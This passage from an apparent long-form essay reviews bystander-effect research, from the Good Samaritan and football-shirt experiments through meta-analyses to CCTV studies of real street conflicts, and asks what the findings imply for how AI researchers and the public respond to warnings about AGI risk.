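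The post also highlights the students with time to spare, who averaged 3.8 if they were to speak on the parable and 1.7 if they were to speak on careers, but these averages come from five and three students respectively. The overall helping rates, 53% for the parable group and 29% for the careers group, are also affected by a slight imbalance, since more of the careers group were in a great hurry and fewer had time to spare. If hurry had been the only influence, this imbalance would have produced a gap of about five percentage points, a small part of the 24 that Darley and Batson observed.

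Even a much larger version of the experiment couldn't have shown whether any effect of the parable came from its being a religious text or from its being a story about helping. *Who helps the samaritan?*, a later conceptual replication, used a design that can separate the two. Christian undergraduates read benevolent verses attributed to the Bible, benevolent verses attributed to American statesmen, or quotations unrelated to benevolence. They then had a chance to pick up some dropped envelopes. Like the disputed half of the 1973 experiment, this design varied what participants read, so it doesn't test the effect of hurry.

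Darley and Batson's findings about religious character call for even more caution. They measured how far students saw religion as a means to other ends, as an end in itself and as a search for meaning, and none of the three measures predicted whether a student would help. Among the 16 students who helped, those who saw religion as a search for meaning helped more tentatively and were less likely to refuse to leave. The researchers had not predicted this and found it after many other tests. *Good Samaritans in experiments* counts 15 tests that could have produced a false positive, so a fluke is about as likely here as among the 16 measures in the seizure experiment.

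### People working to deadlines

The effect of hurry suggests that people working to a deadline, or racing a competitor as AI companies do, may fail to act on a warning even without pressure from colleagues, either because they don't take it in or because they feel they owe it to someone to keep going. Sarah Lyons-Padilla, in a Stanford guide based on the experiment, recommends reducing time pressure so that people notice more around them and respond more readily to others in need. This is sensible advice for individuals. But the students met the man once, in an alley, and had only a few moments to respond, whereas an organisation may have months to consider a warning, can hear it repeatedly and can pay people to look for trouble while everyone else is busy. It can also set its own deadlines, or keep to them after fully understanding the danger. An experiment on 40 people walking alone can't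 show how often organisations do either.

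## How group membership and competence change helping

The man in the doorway was a stranger to the seminary students, and nothing marked him as a member of their group. Social-identity psychologists think this matters a good deal. They hold that people see themselves partly as members of groups, and that the group they have in mind changes with the situation. A woman might think of herself as a surgeon at work, a Scot abroad and a parent at the school gate. On this view, she will be more willing to help members of the group she has in mind, and they will influence her more than outsiders do.

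A bystander can have ties to the victim, to the other bystanders, or to both. Only ties between bystanders can explain why people are less likely to help when others are present, but the best-known experiment on group membership and helping tested the effect of ties to the victim.

### Football shirts and an injured runner

*Identity and Emergency Intervention* (Levine, Prosser and colleagues, 2005) adapted the Good Samaritan experiment for English football supporters. The researchers put up posters at Lancaster University asking for supporters of any Premier League club, but invited only Manchester United supporters, so that nobody would guess that the club mattered. Forty-five male students came one at a time and filled in questionnaires about their team. An experimenter then started walking each student to another building to watch a video, but left him to walk the last part alone. As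 the student neared a corner, a runner slipped on a grass bank about 15 feet away, clutched his ankle and shouted in pain.

The runner wore a Manchester United shirt, a shirt of United's rival Liverpool, or a plain sports shirt. A student counted as helping if he at least stopped to ask whether the runner needed help. In a second experiment, the researchers told 32 other students who supported United that they were studying football fans in general, and asked what the students shared with other fans.

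| Runner's shirt | Helped, after questions about supporting United | Helped, after questions about being a football fan |
|---|---|---|
| Manchester United | 12 of 13 (92%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Liverpool | 3 of 10 (30%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Plain | 4 of 12 (33%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |

In the first experiment, the students helped the runner more often when he wore a United shirt. They helped him about as often in a Liverpool shirt as when he showed no team allegiance, so there was no sign that the Liverpool shirt discouraged help.

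The table leaves out 13 students who, according to hidden observers, had not noticed that the runner needed help. Some of them may have been pretending, since he was shouting 15 feet away. The observers also knew which shirt each student would see. But the first experiment's result holds even if all the students who supposedly noticed nothing count as failing to help. The helping rates are then 80% for the United shirt, 27% for the plain one and 20% for Liverpool, and chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the clubs only about three times in 1,000.

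The second experiment provides weaker evidence. The claim that students helped the rival because they were thinking of a wider group rests mainly on the rise from three in ten to seven in ten. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 18% of the time. Levine and colleagues also acknowledge that they told these students about the positive side of being a fan, which may have prompted them to be helpful, though if it did, the runner in the plain shirt did not benefit.

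The shirt did not reliably affect the students' ratings of how serious the accident was. This suggests that it affected whether a student felt the runner was his concern, not whether he thought the runner was hurt. But every student was alone, so neither experiment shows whether a shared identity changes the effect of having other bystanders present.

People can also widen their group without an experimenter's prompting. According to the University of Sussex's *Effects of social identity on responses to mass emergency evacuation (ESRC project)*, when disaster struck crowds of football fans, the sense of unity spread from supporters of one team to everybody in danger. These people were already in an emergency, so the finding is weak evidence of how people would respond to a danger that many do not yet believe in.

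### Whether fellow members encourage or inhibit

Levine, Cassidy and colleagues (2002), in *Self-categorization and bystander non-intervention*, varied whether bystanders appeared to belong to the same group. According to Rovira, Southern and colleagues (2021), in *Bystander Affiliation Influences Intervention Behavior*, participants watched security-camera footage of violence beside two confederates, who either favoured stepping in or argued against it. The confederates influenced participants only when they appeared to belong to the participants' group. This influence could encourage or discourage intervention, so a shared group helps the victim only if the other bystanders favour helping.

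Levine, Reicher and colleagues (2002), in *Promoting Intervention Against Violent Crime*, concluded that when the attacker also belongs to the bystanders' group, bystanders are unlikely to step in if the group regards the violence as legitimate, but more likely to if it brings shame on the group.

Rovira and colleagues cite a 2008 paper by Mark Levine and Simon Crowther as evidence that a larger group can encourage helping as well as inhibit it. In a scenario involving street violence, adding bystanders made people less willing to step in when the others were strangers but more willing when they were friends. This fits the earlier finding that pairs of friends responded to a fall more often than pairs of strangers. In another of Levine and Crowther's experiments, where people were physically together and the victim was a woman, adding women to a group of women increased helping, but adding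 men to a group of men did not.

Shared identity alone does not explain some of their results. Women intervened less when more men were present, whereas men intervened more when more women were present, even though the men had no more in common with a larger audience of women than with a smaller one. The men may have felt that women expected them to step in, in which case fear of looking bad made them act instead of holding them back.

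A virtual-reality experiment by Rovira and colleagues found that onlookers from the same group can inhibit helping. Forty male supporters of the London club Arsenal each entered a virtual pub and chatted with a virtual Arsenal supporter. Another man then threatened this supporter and finally shoved him, while three virtual customers looked on. Seventeen of 20 participants intervened, by speaking up or stepping in, when the onlookers wore unbranded shirts, but only 8 of 20 did when the onlookers wore Arsenal shirts. What the onlookers said about intervening made no measurable difference, though about half of the participants had not noticed them urging anything.

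Rovira and colleagues argue that people share responsibility only with those who seem equally obliged to help. An Arsenal supporter could leave it to other Arsenal supporters to defend the victim, but could not expect outsiders to do so. This is plausible, though it may partly be an explanation after the fact. They say they expected more intervention beside outsiders, yet their sample-size calculation assumed the opposite. They also conclude that people helped less beside Arsenal onlookers than they would have alone, but that comparison uses just ten people from an earlier experiment, and the difference was not statistically reliable.

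The evidence that a tie to the victim increases helping is more consistent. *Bystander Responses to a Violent Incident in an Immersive Virtual Environment* (2013), another virtual-reality experiment, found that Arsenal supporters with no other bystanders present were more likely to intervene for a fellow supporter than for a football fan with no obvious allegiance. Ties between bystanders can either encourage or discourage helping. Colleagues' calm is probably what reassures an AI researcher most, but for the same reason their alarm should be harder to dismiss than an outsider's.

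### What skill does to the effect of company

Competence can also change helping in more than one way. Suppose 50% of untrained people help when alone and 25% help with others present. If a first-aid course raised those figures to 75% and 50%, people would help more often, but the presence of others would still reduce helping. If it raised both to 75%, the presence of others would no longer affect helping. An experimenter can tell these outcomes apart only by testing trained and untrained people both alone and with others present.

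In a 1971 study, Alan Kazdin and James Bryan led some people to believe that they had performed well on a test. These people more often agreed to give blood, even when the test had nothing to do with giving blood. Feeling capable apparently made people more willing to help in general. But many people who volunteer never go through with it, and a request for blood is not an emergency in which each bystander can wait for another to act. The study provides no evidence that competence removes the effect of having other bystanders present.

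In 1988, Robert Cramer and colleagues compared nursing students with students on general courses. Each student heard a workman fall from a ladder, either while alone or beside a passive confederate. The confederate's presence made the general students less likely to help but made little difference to the nursing students. In this experiment, skill seemed to remove the effect of another person's presence. However, the nursing students had chosen their profession and may have differed from the others in more than skill. A nurse would also be blamed more than a student on a general course for ignoring an injured man.

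Pantin and Carver (1982), in *Induced Competence and the Bystander Effect*, partly avoided this problem by creating the competence themselves, showing some students films about first aid and emergencies. When someone seemed to be choking a few weeks later, the presence of other people inhibited these students less than it inhibited students who had not seen the films.

Lance Shotland and Wendy Heinold got a less encouraging result for first aid training when they staged an accident with arterial bleeding. People with Red Cross training were no more likely to intervene than people without it, but when they did, they gave much more effective help, enough by one estimate to save up to 28 more lives in 80 such accidents.

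Kono, Takaishi and colleagues (2024), in *Bystanders’ willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest*, asked 1,088 people in Japan what they would do if somebody collapsed at a railway station. People who had taken a defibrillator course were still less willing to run for help, fetch a defibrillator or use one when the platform was crowded than when it was nearly empty, so training did not remove the effect of other people's presence. However, more than half of the trained respondents had taken their last course at least five years earlier, and all of them were predicting how they would act in an imagined emergency.

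### Leaving the job to someone better qualified

Skilled bystanders may be more likely to act, but whether unskilled bystanders defer to them, and so act less, is a separate question that needs its own evidence. In the seizure experiment, all five students who thought a premedical student was listening reported the fit. They did not defer, but five people are far too few to settle the question.

Schwartz and Clausen's larger version of that experiment provides the most direct evidence for deference. Women were slowest to respond when another bystander was medically competent, and in that situation more of them reported the emergency and fewer went to help directly. The slowing was particularly strong among women who tended to accept excuses for not being responsible. The women seem to have left treatment to the expert while still taking responsibility for raising the alarm.

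The Japanese survey has a similar pattern. These are the shares of people willing to take each action on a nearly empty platform:

| Staff in view | Run and call for help | Fetch a defibrillator | Use a defibrillator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 60% | 43% |
| Kiosk staff | 89% | 57% | 35% |
| Station staff or security guards | 88% | 53% | 32% |

Having station staff nearby did not change people's willingness to call for help, but it made them less willing to use a defibrillator, which seemed to need training. Kono and colleagues attribute this to the presence of competent people. Their figures give some reason to doubt that explanation, because a newspaper seller at a kiosk lowered willingness to use the defibrillator by about eight percentage points, compared with ten for station staff and guards. Most of the drop may therefore have come from the presence of anyone who worked there,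 whether or not that person was likely to know how to use one. On a crowded platform, the differences between the three conditions were too small to be reliable.

Korte gave his participants a personality scale of deference before the staged asthma attack, and those who reached the victim scored almost the same as those who did not. The strapped-down listeners in his experiment were less free to act but no less skilled.

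The evidence for deference is fairly weak, consisting mainly of one experiment in which women showed the effect and one survey about imaginary emergencies. It is still reasonable to guess that people leave difficult tasks to those who seem qualified, and often they should. A patient is better off being treated by a doctor than by an untrained bystander. The danger is that the doctor does nothing while the others assume he is handling it.

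### When the experts disagree

Experts on AGI are easy to find, but they disagree about how close it is and how dangerous it will be. It isn't clear whether people should respond to such a risk by acting boldly, as skilled bystanders do, or by deferring to experts, as unskilled bystanders do.

The experiment with nursing students is only partly reassuring about AI researchers. Company hardly inhibited the people with relevant skills, but a nurse who finds a man lying under a ladder can see that he is hurt and has learned what to do next. Knowing how to train a language model doesn't teach an engineer how to stop a competitor from training a dangerous one. An expert on AI can still get stuck at the fourth of Latané and Darley's five steps, knowing what to do.

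Deference seems a better fit for everyone else. A voter who knows that thousands of specialists work on AI may leave the problem to them, much as a commuter leaves the defibrillator to a guard. But the experiments gave bystanders only one kind of expert, whose competence nobody questioned. None had two doctors disagree about whether a patient was ill. Disagreement might weaken deference, because there is no longer one opinion to defer to. It might also let people choose whichever expert says they don't need to act.

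Even if the public defers to experts, it can still speak up. The women in Schwartz and Clausen's experiment reported more when an expert was listening, and the Japanese respondents were just as willing to run for help. The equivalent for AGI would be to press governments and companies to act while leaving the technical work to specialists. People who do nothing because they are waiting for the experts to agree are not hiding alarm out of embarrassment, as the students in Yudkowsky's account were, so a consensus among the experts would probably do more to move them than making alarm socially acceptable.

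## Meta-analyses and the replication record

Most of the experiments described so far tested a few dozen people, and several of the best-known percentages would have changed a lot if one or two participants had acted differently. These are also the ones that became famous, often because their results were striking. Reviews that pool many studies give a better idea of how much the presence of others usually inhibits people, and of how typical the smoke-filled room result was.

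### Latané and Nida's count

In 1981, Latané and Nida published the first large review, which covered more than 50 studies and at least 6,000 people. In 48 of 56 comparisons, people who were alone helped more often than people in groups, according to *Bystander Effect*, a teaching text by Barleben and O’Mahony. Overall, about 75% of people helped when alone, compared with fewer than 53% in groups.

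These figures are individual likelihoods, but some of the underlying numbers are estimates. When the other bystanders were confederates or recorded voices, Latané and Nida could simply count the participants who helped. In a group of real participants, one person's help leaves the others with nothing to do, so they worked backwards from how often anybody in the group helped. If somebody helps in a share P of groups of n people, and people decide separately, each person's chance of helping is:

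1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

In the studies of real groups, somebody helped in 51% of pairs on average. Each person's chance of helping was therefore about 30% if the two decided separately, or 51% if they always acted together. Both figures are below the 61% average for people who were alone in studies of this kind, so the conclusion that people are less likely to help in company holds under either assumption.

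Counting how many comparisons went each way, which statisticians call vote counting, is a good way to rule out luck. If company made no difference, a split at least as lopsided as 48 to 8 would occur about once in 20 million tries. (The real odds are less extreme, because some comparisons reused the same lone participants.)

A vote count, which tallies how many comparisons went the expected way, is nearly useless for judging the size of an effect. If the presence of others cuts helping from 75% to 53%, and each study has about ten people in each condition, roughly 48 of 56 comparisons should go the expected way. The same count is likely if the presence of others cuts helping only from 75% to 70% and each study has about 180 people in each condition. A vote count also gives a study of 20 people the same weight as a study of 200, and it can't include studies that researchers never published.

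The claim that a victim is safer with one witness than with several also depends on how the studies are weighted. Latané and Nida concluded that it was generally true, but Stalder points out that they had counted every comparison equally. When they weighted the comparisons by sample size, groups were at least as likely to help as lone individuals. They acknowledged the discrepancy and had reasons for preferring the unweighted figures, but the claim is still not very secure. The evidence on individuals is much firmer. In all three kinds of study that Stalder reanalysed, each person's chance of helping fell as the group grew, with correlations between −0.39 and −0.53.

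### The size of the effect in the 2011 review

Fischer and colleagues published a meta-analysis in 2011 that covered research from the 1960s to 2010. They averaged 105 independent effect sizes, based on more than 7,700 participants, and found a Hedges' g of −0.35, which is between small and moderate by the usual rule of thumb.

A standard formula converts this effect size into helping rates by dividing the odds that a lone person helps by e^(0.35 × π/√3), or about 1.9. If 75% of people help when alone, their odds of helping are 3 to 1. With others present, the odds fall to about 1.6 to 1, so 61% help. By the same method, a rate of 90% falls to 83%, and a rate of 50% falls to 35%.

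The conversion also works in reverse, so it can put the famous experiments on the same scale.

| Comparison | Helped or responded when alone | Helped or responded in company | Approximate g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke, with two passive confederates | 75% | 10% | −1.8 |
| Seizure, with four other listeners | 85% | 31% | −1.4 |
| Kinateder and Warren's fire alarm, with one passive confederate | 52% | 18% | −0.9 |
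| Latané and Nida's overall rates | 75% | 53% | −0.5 |
| Pooled estimate from 2011, applied to a rate of 75% | 75% | 61% | −0.35 |

The effect in the smoke experiment was about five times the average. With only ten students in the confederate condition, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to −3, but even −0.6 is much stronger than the average of −0.35. If the effect had been of average size, about six in ten students would have reported the smoke with confederates present. Anyone who uses the drop from 75% to 10% as a guide to how people generally behave in groups is therefore relying on an unusually strong result.

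A bystander effect of average size would also be unlikely to stop everyone in a group from acting. If three people each had a 61% chance of reporting smoke and decided independently, at least one would report it about 94% of the time.

### When the effect weakens or reverses

The average covers very different situations. Fischer and colleagues tested which features of a study went with a stronger or weaker effect. *Personal distress and the influence of bystanders on responding to an emergency* cites their finding that the effect grows with the number of bystanders. Urschler (2016), in *To help, or not to help, that is not the only question*, a doctoral thesis Fischer supervised, describes two more, on the studies' setting and date.

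| Feature | Stronger bystander effect | Weaker bystander effect |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | The situation does not seem dangerous | The situation seems dangerous |
| Perpetrator | Absent | Present |
| Cost of stepping in | Not physical | Physical |
| Other bystanders | Passive confederates | Real participants |
| Familiarity | Strangers | Not strangers |
| Sex of the bystanders | Mixed or all female | All male |
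| Number of bystanders | More | Fewer |
| Setting | Laboratory | Field |
| Date of the study | Before 1975 | Later |

Many AI researchers know one another and nobody has instructed them to look calm, which should weaken the bystander effect. But the effect may be stronger because there is no attacker and those who speak out risk their careers rather than physical injury. Danger is the hardest feature to apply, because people whose colleagues' calm has convinced them that AGI is safe will not perceive the danger.

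Company sometimes makes people more likely to act. Urschler describes a 1976 experiment by Schwartz and Gottlieb in which participants discussed an embarrassing topic over an intercom and heard an intruder start a fight with one of the others. Participants who believed others were also listening were more likely to intervene than those who thought they were alone. In 1985, Harari, Harari and White staged an attempted rape in a car park and found that passers-by intervened more often when they were in groups of two or three. The higher rate for groups doesn't necessarily mean that company made any individual more likely to act, though. If a lone passer-by would step in 60% of the time, at least one of two people acting independently would step in 84% of the time.

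In a 1971 experiment by Horowitz, people helped more when they believed they were among members of a competent service group than when they were alone. Urschler cites this as further evidence that bystanders welcome physical backup, while Stalder, drawing on Rutkowski and colleagues, argues that members of a social-service group expect one another to help. Stalder's explanation seems more convincing, because Horowitz's bystanders were separated from one another and physical backup was not close at hand. It also matters more for AGI, where physical strength is no use but a profession that expects its members to raise concerns might help.

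Personal responsibility can also remove the effect. In a field study by Chekroun and Brauer, an actor either drew graffiti in a shopping-centre lift or threw a plastic bottle into the bushes of a public park. People were less willing to object to the graffiti when others were present, but the presence of others made no difference in the park, which people may have felt belonged to them. Baumeister and colleagues found in 1988 that participants told they were group leaders were more willing to intervene in a staged emergency than ordinary members. If this applies outside the laboratory, an AI company could reduce inhibition by making a named person responsible for responding to warnings.

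Other researchers sometimes exaggerate the findings on danger. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, an analysis of how onlookers tried to intervene during the killing, cites the meta-analysis as demonstrating that the bystander effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies. Fischer and colleagues found that the effect was weaker in such emergencies on average, and that it disappeared or reversed in only some of them.

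### How far to trust the pooled figure

Fischer and colleagues used a fixed-effects model, which is usually taken to assume that every study estimates the same true effect and that results differ only by chance. On that assumption, 7,700 participants are enough to estimate the average effect to within roughly 0.05 of −0.35. But the assumption is hard to reconcile with their own evidence that the effect varies with danger, familiarity and many other factors. If the true effect were −0.7 in half of all situations and zero in the other half, the average would be −0.35 even though no situation had an effect of that size.

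The main alternative, a random-effects model, allows the true effect to vary between studies and estimates its average and spread. It usually gives a wider margin of error and gives small studies more weight, which is a drawback if small studies tend to overestimate the effect. The fixed-effects figure is a reasonable summary of the experiments that researchers happened to run, but a poor forecast for a situation as new as AGI.

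Similar caution applies to the moderators. Fischer and colleagues compared studies designed by different people for different purposes, and several features in the table tend to occur together. A scene with a violent attacker has a perpetrator, is dangerous and makes intervening physically risky, so these three moderators may largely reflect a single difference between studies. Laboratory experiments are also more likely to use passive confederates and strangers as the other bystanders. Urschler welcomes the weaker effect in field studies as good news about real life, and it may be, but part of the difference between laboratory and field results could come from who the other bystanders were.

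Urschler suggests that the effect was weaker after 1975 because people had learned about bystander behaviour, perhaps from researchers who explained it to participants after their experiments. But too few people probably took part to change how the public behaves. More likely, later researchers looked for conditions in which the effect would fail, and some early results were exaggerated because the studies were small.

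Publication bias, journals' preference for significant results, inflates the effects reported in small studies. Suppose an experimenter tests 20 people alone and 20 in company, and 15 of those alone help. By Fisher's exact test, the difference is significant only if seven or fewer of those in company help, a drop of at least 40 percentage points. An effect of −0.35 would typically produce a drop of about 14 points. If journals accepted only significant results from experiments of this size, readers would conclude that the effect of company was about three times its real size.

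The average sample in the 2011 review was about 73 people. A study that size would detect an effect of −0.35 only about a quarter of the time. The true average effect may therefore be weaker than the published one, and large projects that repeat social-science experiments usually find smaller effects than the originals.

The true effect is very unlikely to be zero. Halving the pooled estimate would require unpublished studies of roughly another 7,700 people that found no effect on average. Latané and Nida's review also includes eight comparisons that went against the expected direction, which shows that contrary results could get published. If the true effect were −0.35 and every comparison had 73 participants, about 50 of the 56 comparisons should have gone in the expected direction, which is close to the 48 that did.

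A larger problem for Yudkowsky's argument is that the pooled estimate combines pluralistic ignorance, diffusion of responsibility and evaluation apprehension. Urschler acknowledges that after more than 45 years of research, psychologists still do not know exactly how each one influences helping, or whether experimenters can trigger them separately. Nobody can say how much of the −0.35 comes from the fear of looking foolish. Most studies also concern individuals, whereas AI companies and governments may be waiting for one another. Urschler mentions early signs that groups can inhibit other groups, but these come from unpublished work by Fischer's team.

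### Later studies of behaviour

No newer meta-analysis of the bystander effect as a whole appears to have replaced the 2011 review, though there are reviews of particular areas. *A Systematic Review Exploring Variables Related to Bystander Intervention* covers sexual violence and includes 17 studies that considered the presence of other bystanders. Some found that their presence made people less likely to intervene, and some found the opposite. *Barriers to action* (2026), a review of bystanders in emergencies, emphasises a lack of knowledge, skills and confidence, which can stop people from acting even when they are alone.

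The most useful newer experiments measured what people actually did. In *Young Children Show the Bystander Effect in Helping Situations*, Plötner, Over and colleagues (2015) gave five-year-olds a chance to help an experimenter. Nearly all the children helped when they were alone, but significantly fewer did when other people were available to help. When the others were present but a barrier kept them from helping, the children helped as readily as when they were alone.

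This is unusually clear evidence for diffusion of responsibility, and it improves on Korte's attempt at a similar test with strapped-down listeners. The people behind the barrier did not inhibit the children, as they should have if the children had simply been shy of an audience. But five-year-olds may worry less than adults about looking foolish, and the experimenter's need for help was not an ambiguous danger, so the result does little to explain why adults sit still in smoke.

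The effect also occurs by email. Scaffidi Abbate, Misuraca and colleagues (2022), in *Prosocial priming and bystander effect in an online context*, emailed a plea for help to people either alone or along with 14 others. Fewer people replied when there were other recipients, which agrees with the earlier email studies that Stalder examined. The drop disappeared when the researchers first primed people with the idea of helping others. The priming result is more doubtful, because many priming effects have failed to replicate.

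In a study of Amsterdam bars, van Bommel and colleagues found that people who had drunk alcohol helped faster when others were present. If alcohol makes people care less about how they look to others, this is some evidence that evaluation apprehension normally discourages them from helping, which would fit Yudkowsky's account. But people who drink more may also differ from other customers in other ways that affect how they help.

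Some attempts have found no bystander effect. In one experiment in *Personal distress and the influence of bystanders on responding to an emergency*, the number of bystanders had no significant effect on how quickly participants reacted. The experiment had only 30 participants, and pressing a button quickly is rather different from deciding to help somebody.

### Studies of what people say they would do

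Many recent studies ask people to imagine an emergency. This is cheaper than staging one and avoids frightening anyone, but it can miss the bystander effect because people don't expect the presence of others to influence them, as Latané and Darley found.

*Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence*, a Spanish study, asked 806 adults to imagine being the only witness to a man's violence against his partner, and 752 to imagine the same scene with other witnesses. Those who imagined other witnesses rated a bystander's responsibility slightly lower (5.14 on average, against 5.45) and the violence as slightly less severe (6.34 against 6.53). Both differences are about 0.2 standard deviations. But the two groups were almost equally willing to help the victim (6.31 against 6.42), a difference that chance could explain.

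Respondents rated the severity lower even though they had no calm faces to look at. *Bystanders’ Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* describes a similar result from another study, in which people judged milder violence less serious when they read that more passengers were present. Even in an imagined scene, the presence of others may influence how serious people think a situation is, as well as their sense of duty. But the changes in ratings are small, and neither study shows that they would keep anyone from acting.

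Imagined emergencies do sometimes produce the effect. The Japanese railway survey found that people were less willing to help on a crowded platform, and *The Bystander Effect in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), which covers two experiments, reports that bystanders reduced people's intentions to help a social robot. In the second experiment, participants clicked through a scenario on a screen. Such results suggest that the effect extends to new kinds of victim, but participants only had to state an intention, not act on it.

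### Repeating the smoke experiment

Nobody appears to have run a preregistered replication of the smoke experiment, in which researchers would publish their sample size and analysis plan before testing anyone. Television programmes have restaged the scene, but only as demonstrations. Producers choose which footage to show, and a clip of one person sitting in smoke among actors proves nothing unless viewers also know how many others left and how people responded when alone.

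Textbooks often use "replication" loosely as well. Barleben and O'Mahony call the football-shirt experiments a key conceptual replication of Latané and Darley's work, meaning a test of the same idea by a different method. But those experiments tested every student alone, so they could not test the effect of other people's presence. Kinateder and Warren's fire-alarm experiment is much closer to the original. Its effect was about half as large, but still much larger than average.

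An exact repeat would be difficult. An ethics committee would probably object to the irritating fumes, and many students now know the experiment from their textbooks. Latané and Darley needed only 34 students to find a difference between reporting rates of 75% and 10%, but a new team would need a far larger sample. To have a four in five chance of detecting an effect of average size, it would need about 180 people tested alone and 180 tested with others.

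## Security-camera studies of real public conflicts

Experimenters can't start real fights, so their experiments reveal little about how bystanders respond to actual violence, but street cameras record many real fights. In 2020, Philpot and colleagues published the largest study of such footage up to that time and found that somebody tried to help in about nine out of ten conflicts.

### Nine conflicts out of ten

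The footage came from the centres of Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, a small city in northern England. Municipal camera operators had instructions to record every conflict they noticed, from animated arguments to serious violence. Philpot and colleagues kept 219 of the 1,225 clips. They dropped those that showed something other than a conflict, such as a robbery or a traffic accident, those in which police or paramedics were there from the start, and those too dark or broken up to follow. The remaining conflicts lasted about three minutes on average.

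Research assistants identified the two people first involved in each conflict and treated everyone else as a bystander. They counted bystanders as intervening if they made a calming gesture, touched somebody soothingly, got between the two people, pulled or pushed an aggressor away, comforted the victim or gave practical help to someone who was hurt. They did not count joining in the fight as intervening.

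At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and just under four of them intervened. The rate did not differ reliably between the three cities, although people feel much less safe in central Cape Town than in the other two. But only 20 of the 219 conflicts had no intervener, which is too few to rule out sizeable differences between cities.

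Victims were more likely to get help when more people were around. Each additional bystander was associated with about 10% higher odds that somebody would intervene. At that rate, if the chance of help were 90% with ten bystanders, it would be about 96% with twenty.

Earlier researchers had produced much lower figures, which Philpot and colleagues collected:

| How researchers learned about the conflicts | Share in which a bystander tried to calm things or help |
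|---|---|
| Official files on assaults (1983) | 11% |
| Observers in bars (1999 and 2013) | 26% to 40% |
| Police files on public assaults (2017) | 74% |
| Street cameras in three cities (2020) | 91% |

Files and observers probably miss many interventions, since a fight is chaotic and a hand on somebody's shoulder may last only a second. But the figure from the cameras also depends on what counts as an intervention. One open-handed gesture towards an aggressor was enough, and the study does not report how many conflicts had nothing more than that. Philpot and colleagues checked whether including people who comforted the victim had inflated the figure. In a sample of 85 clips, they found only one in which comforting was the only intervention. The cameras recorded no sound, so the researchers could not count people who shouted at the aggressor to stop or said that they were calling the police.

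### What each bystander did

The 90.9% figure is the share of conflicts in which at least one bystander intervened, so it doesn't contradict the bystander effect, which is about how likely each person is to help. Philpot and colleagues say they did not test whether people were less likely to help in company than alone. If 16 bystanders decide separately, each needs only about a 14% chance of intervening for at least one to do so 91% of the time. About 23% of the bystanders in the footage visibly intervened.

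Nobody knows how many of these people would have acted if they had been the only bystander. Experimenters can leave a student alone in a room for comparison, but city centres at night are rarely that empty. The next best comparison is between people in small crowds and people in large ones. Liebst, Philpot and colleagues (2019) made it in *Social relations and presence of others predict bystander intervention*, using footage of 81 assaults reported to the Copenhagen police.

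The researchers had expected the presence of others to make people more likely to intervene, since allies are useful in a fight, but they found the usual bystander effect. A person's odds of intervening were about 72% lower in a crowd with 26 more people. The drop was steepest in small crowds, so adding a third bystander lowered the odds more than adding a thirteenth.

A drop of this size doesn't necessarily make the victim less likely to get help. Suppose each person in a crowd of ten has a 25% chance of intervening. With 26 more people, the Copenhagen result implies each person's chance falls to about 9%. If people decide independently, the chance that at least one intervenes is 94% in the crowd of 10 and 96% in the crowd of 36.

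Liebst and colleagues also question whether the people who did nothing were inhibited. A fight between two people needs only a few peacemakers, and anyone who arrives after they have stepped in may see no reason to join. This effect, which they call helping saturation, could explain the whole result. If every fight drew exactly three helpers, 30% of a crowd of ten would help but only 8% of a crowd of 36, a steeper drop in the odds than the one they found.

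A bystander who stays back because three people are already pulling the fighters apart is right that they don't need him. This is saturation, and it differs from diffusion of responsibility, in which he stays back on the guess that somebody else might step in. Researchers could tell the two apart by looking at the time before anyone has intervened. If people in large crowds are slower to make the first move than their numbers would predict, saturation can't be the reason.

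Knowing somebody in the fight mattered far more than the size of the crowd. The odds of intervening were about 20 times higher for bystanders who knew one of the people involved. At those odds, a bystander with a 10% chance of intervening as a stranger would have about a 70% chance as a friend. The 20-fold estimate may be somewhat too high, because coders may have been more likely to assume that someone who rushed in was a friend, although they could check doubtful cases against police files.

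Friends sometimes intervened aggressively. About three in ten of the Copenhagen interveners pushed, hit or threatened somebody, and some of them did nothing else. At least one person intervened in 85% of the assaults, but this counts people who only joined the fight, so it isn't directly comparable with the 90.9%.

These friendships also make the 90.9% harder to interpret. Philpot and colleagues did not separate friends from strangers, and many people on a night out are with friends. Someone who gets into trouble alone among strangers may be noticeably less than 90% likely to get help.

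### Danger to the victim and to the helper

Lindegaard, Liebst and colleagues (2022), in *Does Danger Level Affect Bystander Intervention in Real-Life Conflicts?*, examined 80 conflicts on camera and found that bystanders were 19 times more likely to intervene when danger was present than when it was absent. In an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, the researchers say they followed the first person to intervene in each conflict and recorded, second by second, how aggressive the two sides were. They classed aggressive gestures as low danger; punches, kicks and shoves as medium; and weapons or attacks on a person on the ground as high.

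Some of this difference is unsurprising, because there may be nothing for a bystander to stop until someone turns aggressive. But the level of danger had no detectable effect. Bystanders were about as likely to step in over aggressive gestures as when someone was being kicked.

The experiments left open whether danger makes people more likely to help by removing doubt or by making inaction more harmful. The camera result points more to doubt. Visible aggression shows people that something is wrong, so a worse attack removes little further doubt. But a worse attack is also more frightening to break up, which might cancel out the greater need for help, and 80 conflicts are not many for comparing three levels of danger. Lindegaard (2025), in *Bystanders form a resource for public safety*, adds that people intervene more forcefully when the violence is worse, so severity may affect how they help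 even if it doesn't affect whether they do.

Intervening was safer than many people would expect. *Cross-National CCTV Footage Shows Low Victimization Risk for Bystander Interveners* (Liebst, Philpot and colleagues, 2020) covers 93 of the clips from Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. Of 337 people who tried only to calm things down, 12 (3.6%) were then physically attacked, compared with one of 602 who stayed out of it. Most of the 12 took a single punch or several shoves, and nobody used a weapon on them.

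The risk was higher in the more serious Copenhagen assaults, where just over one in ten peacemakers came under attack. Those who stepped in may have judged that they could handle the fighters. If so, the 3.6% figure understates the risk for people who judged that they couldn't. The footage is also silent, so it leaves out spoken threats.

### Conflicts outside the footage

Cameras and their operators are concentrated where people expect trouble, so most of this evidence comes from busy nightlife districts, where many of the people involved have been drinking. Bystanders might respond very differently to a quarrel in a suburb or an assault at home. Lindegaard reports that they intervene much less often in robberies of shops and other businesses. A robbery usually ends once the robber has the money, and it may threaten everyone's life, so staying still can be the sensible choice. The nine-in-ten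 figure therefore describes street conflicts, not emergencies in general.

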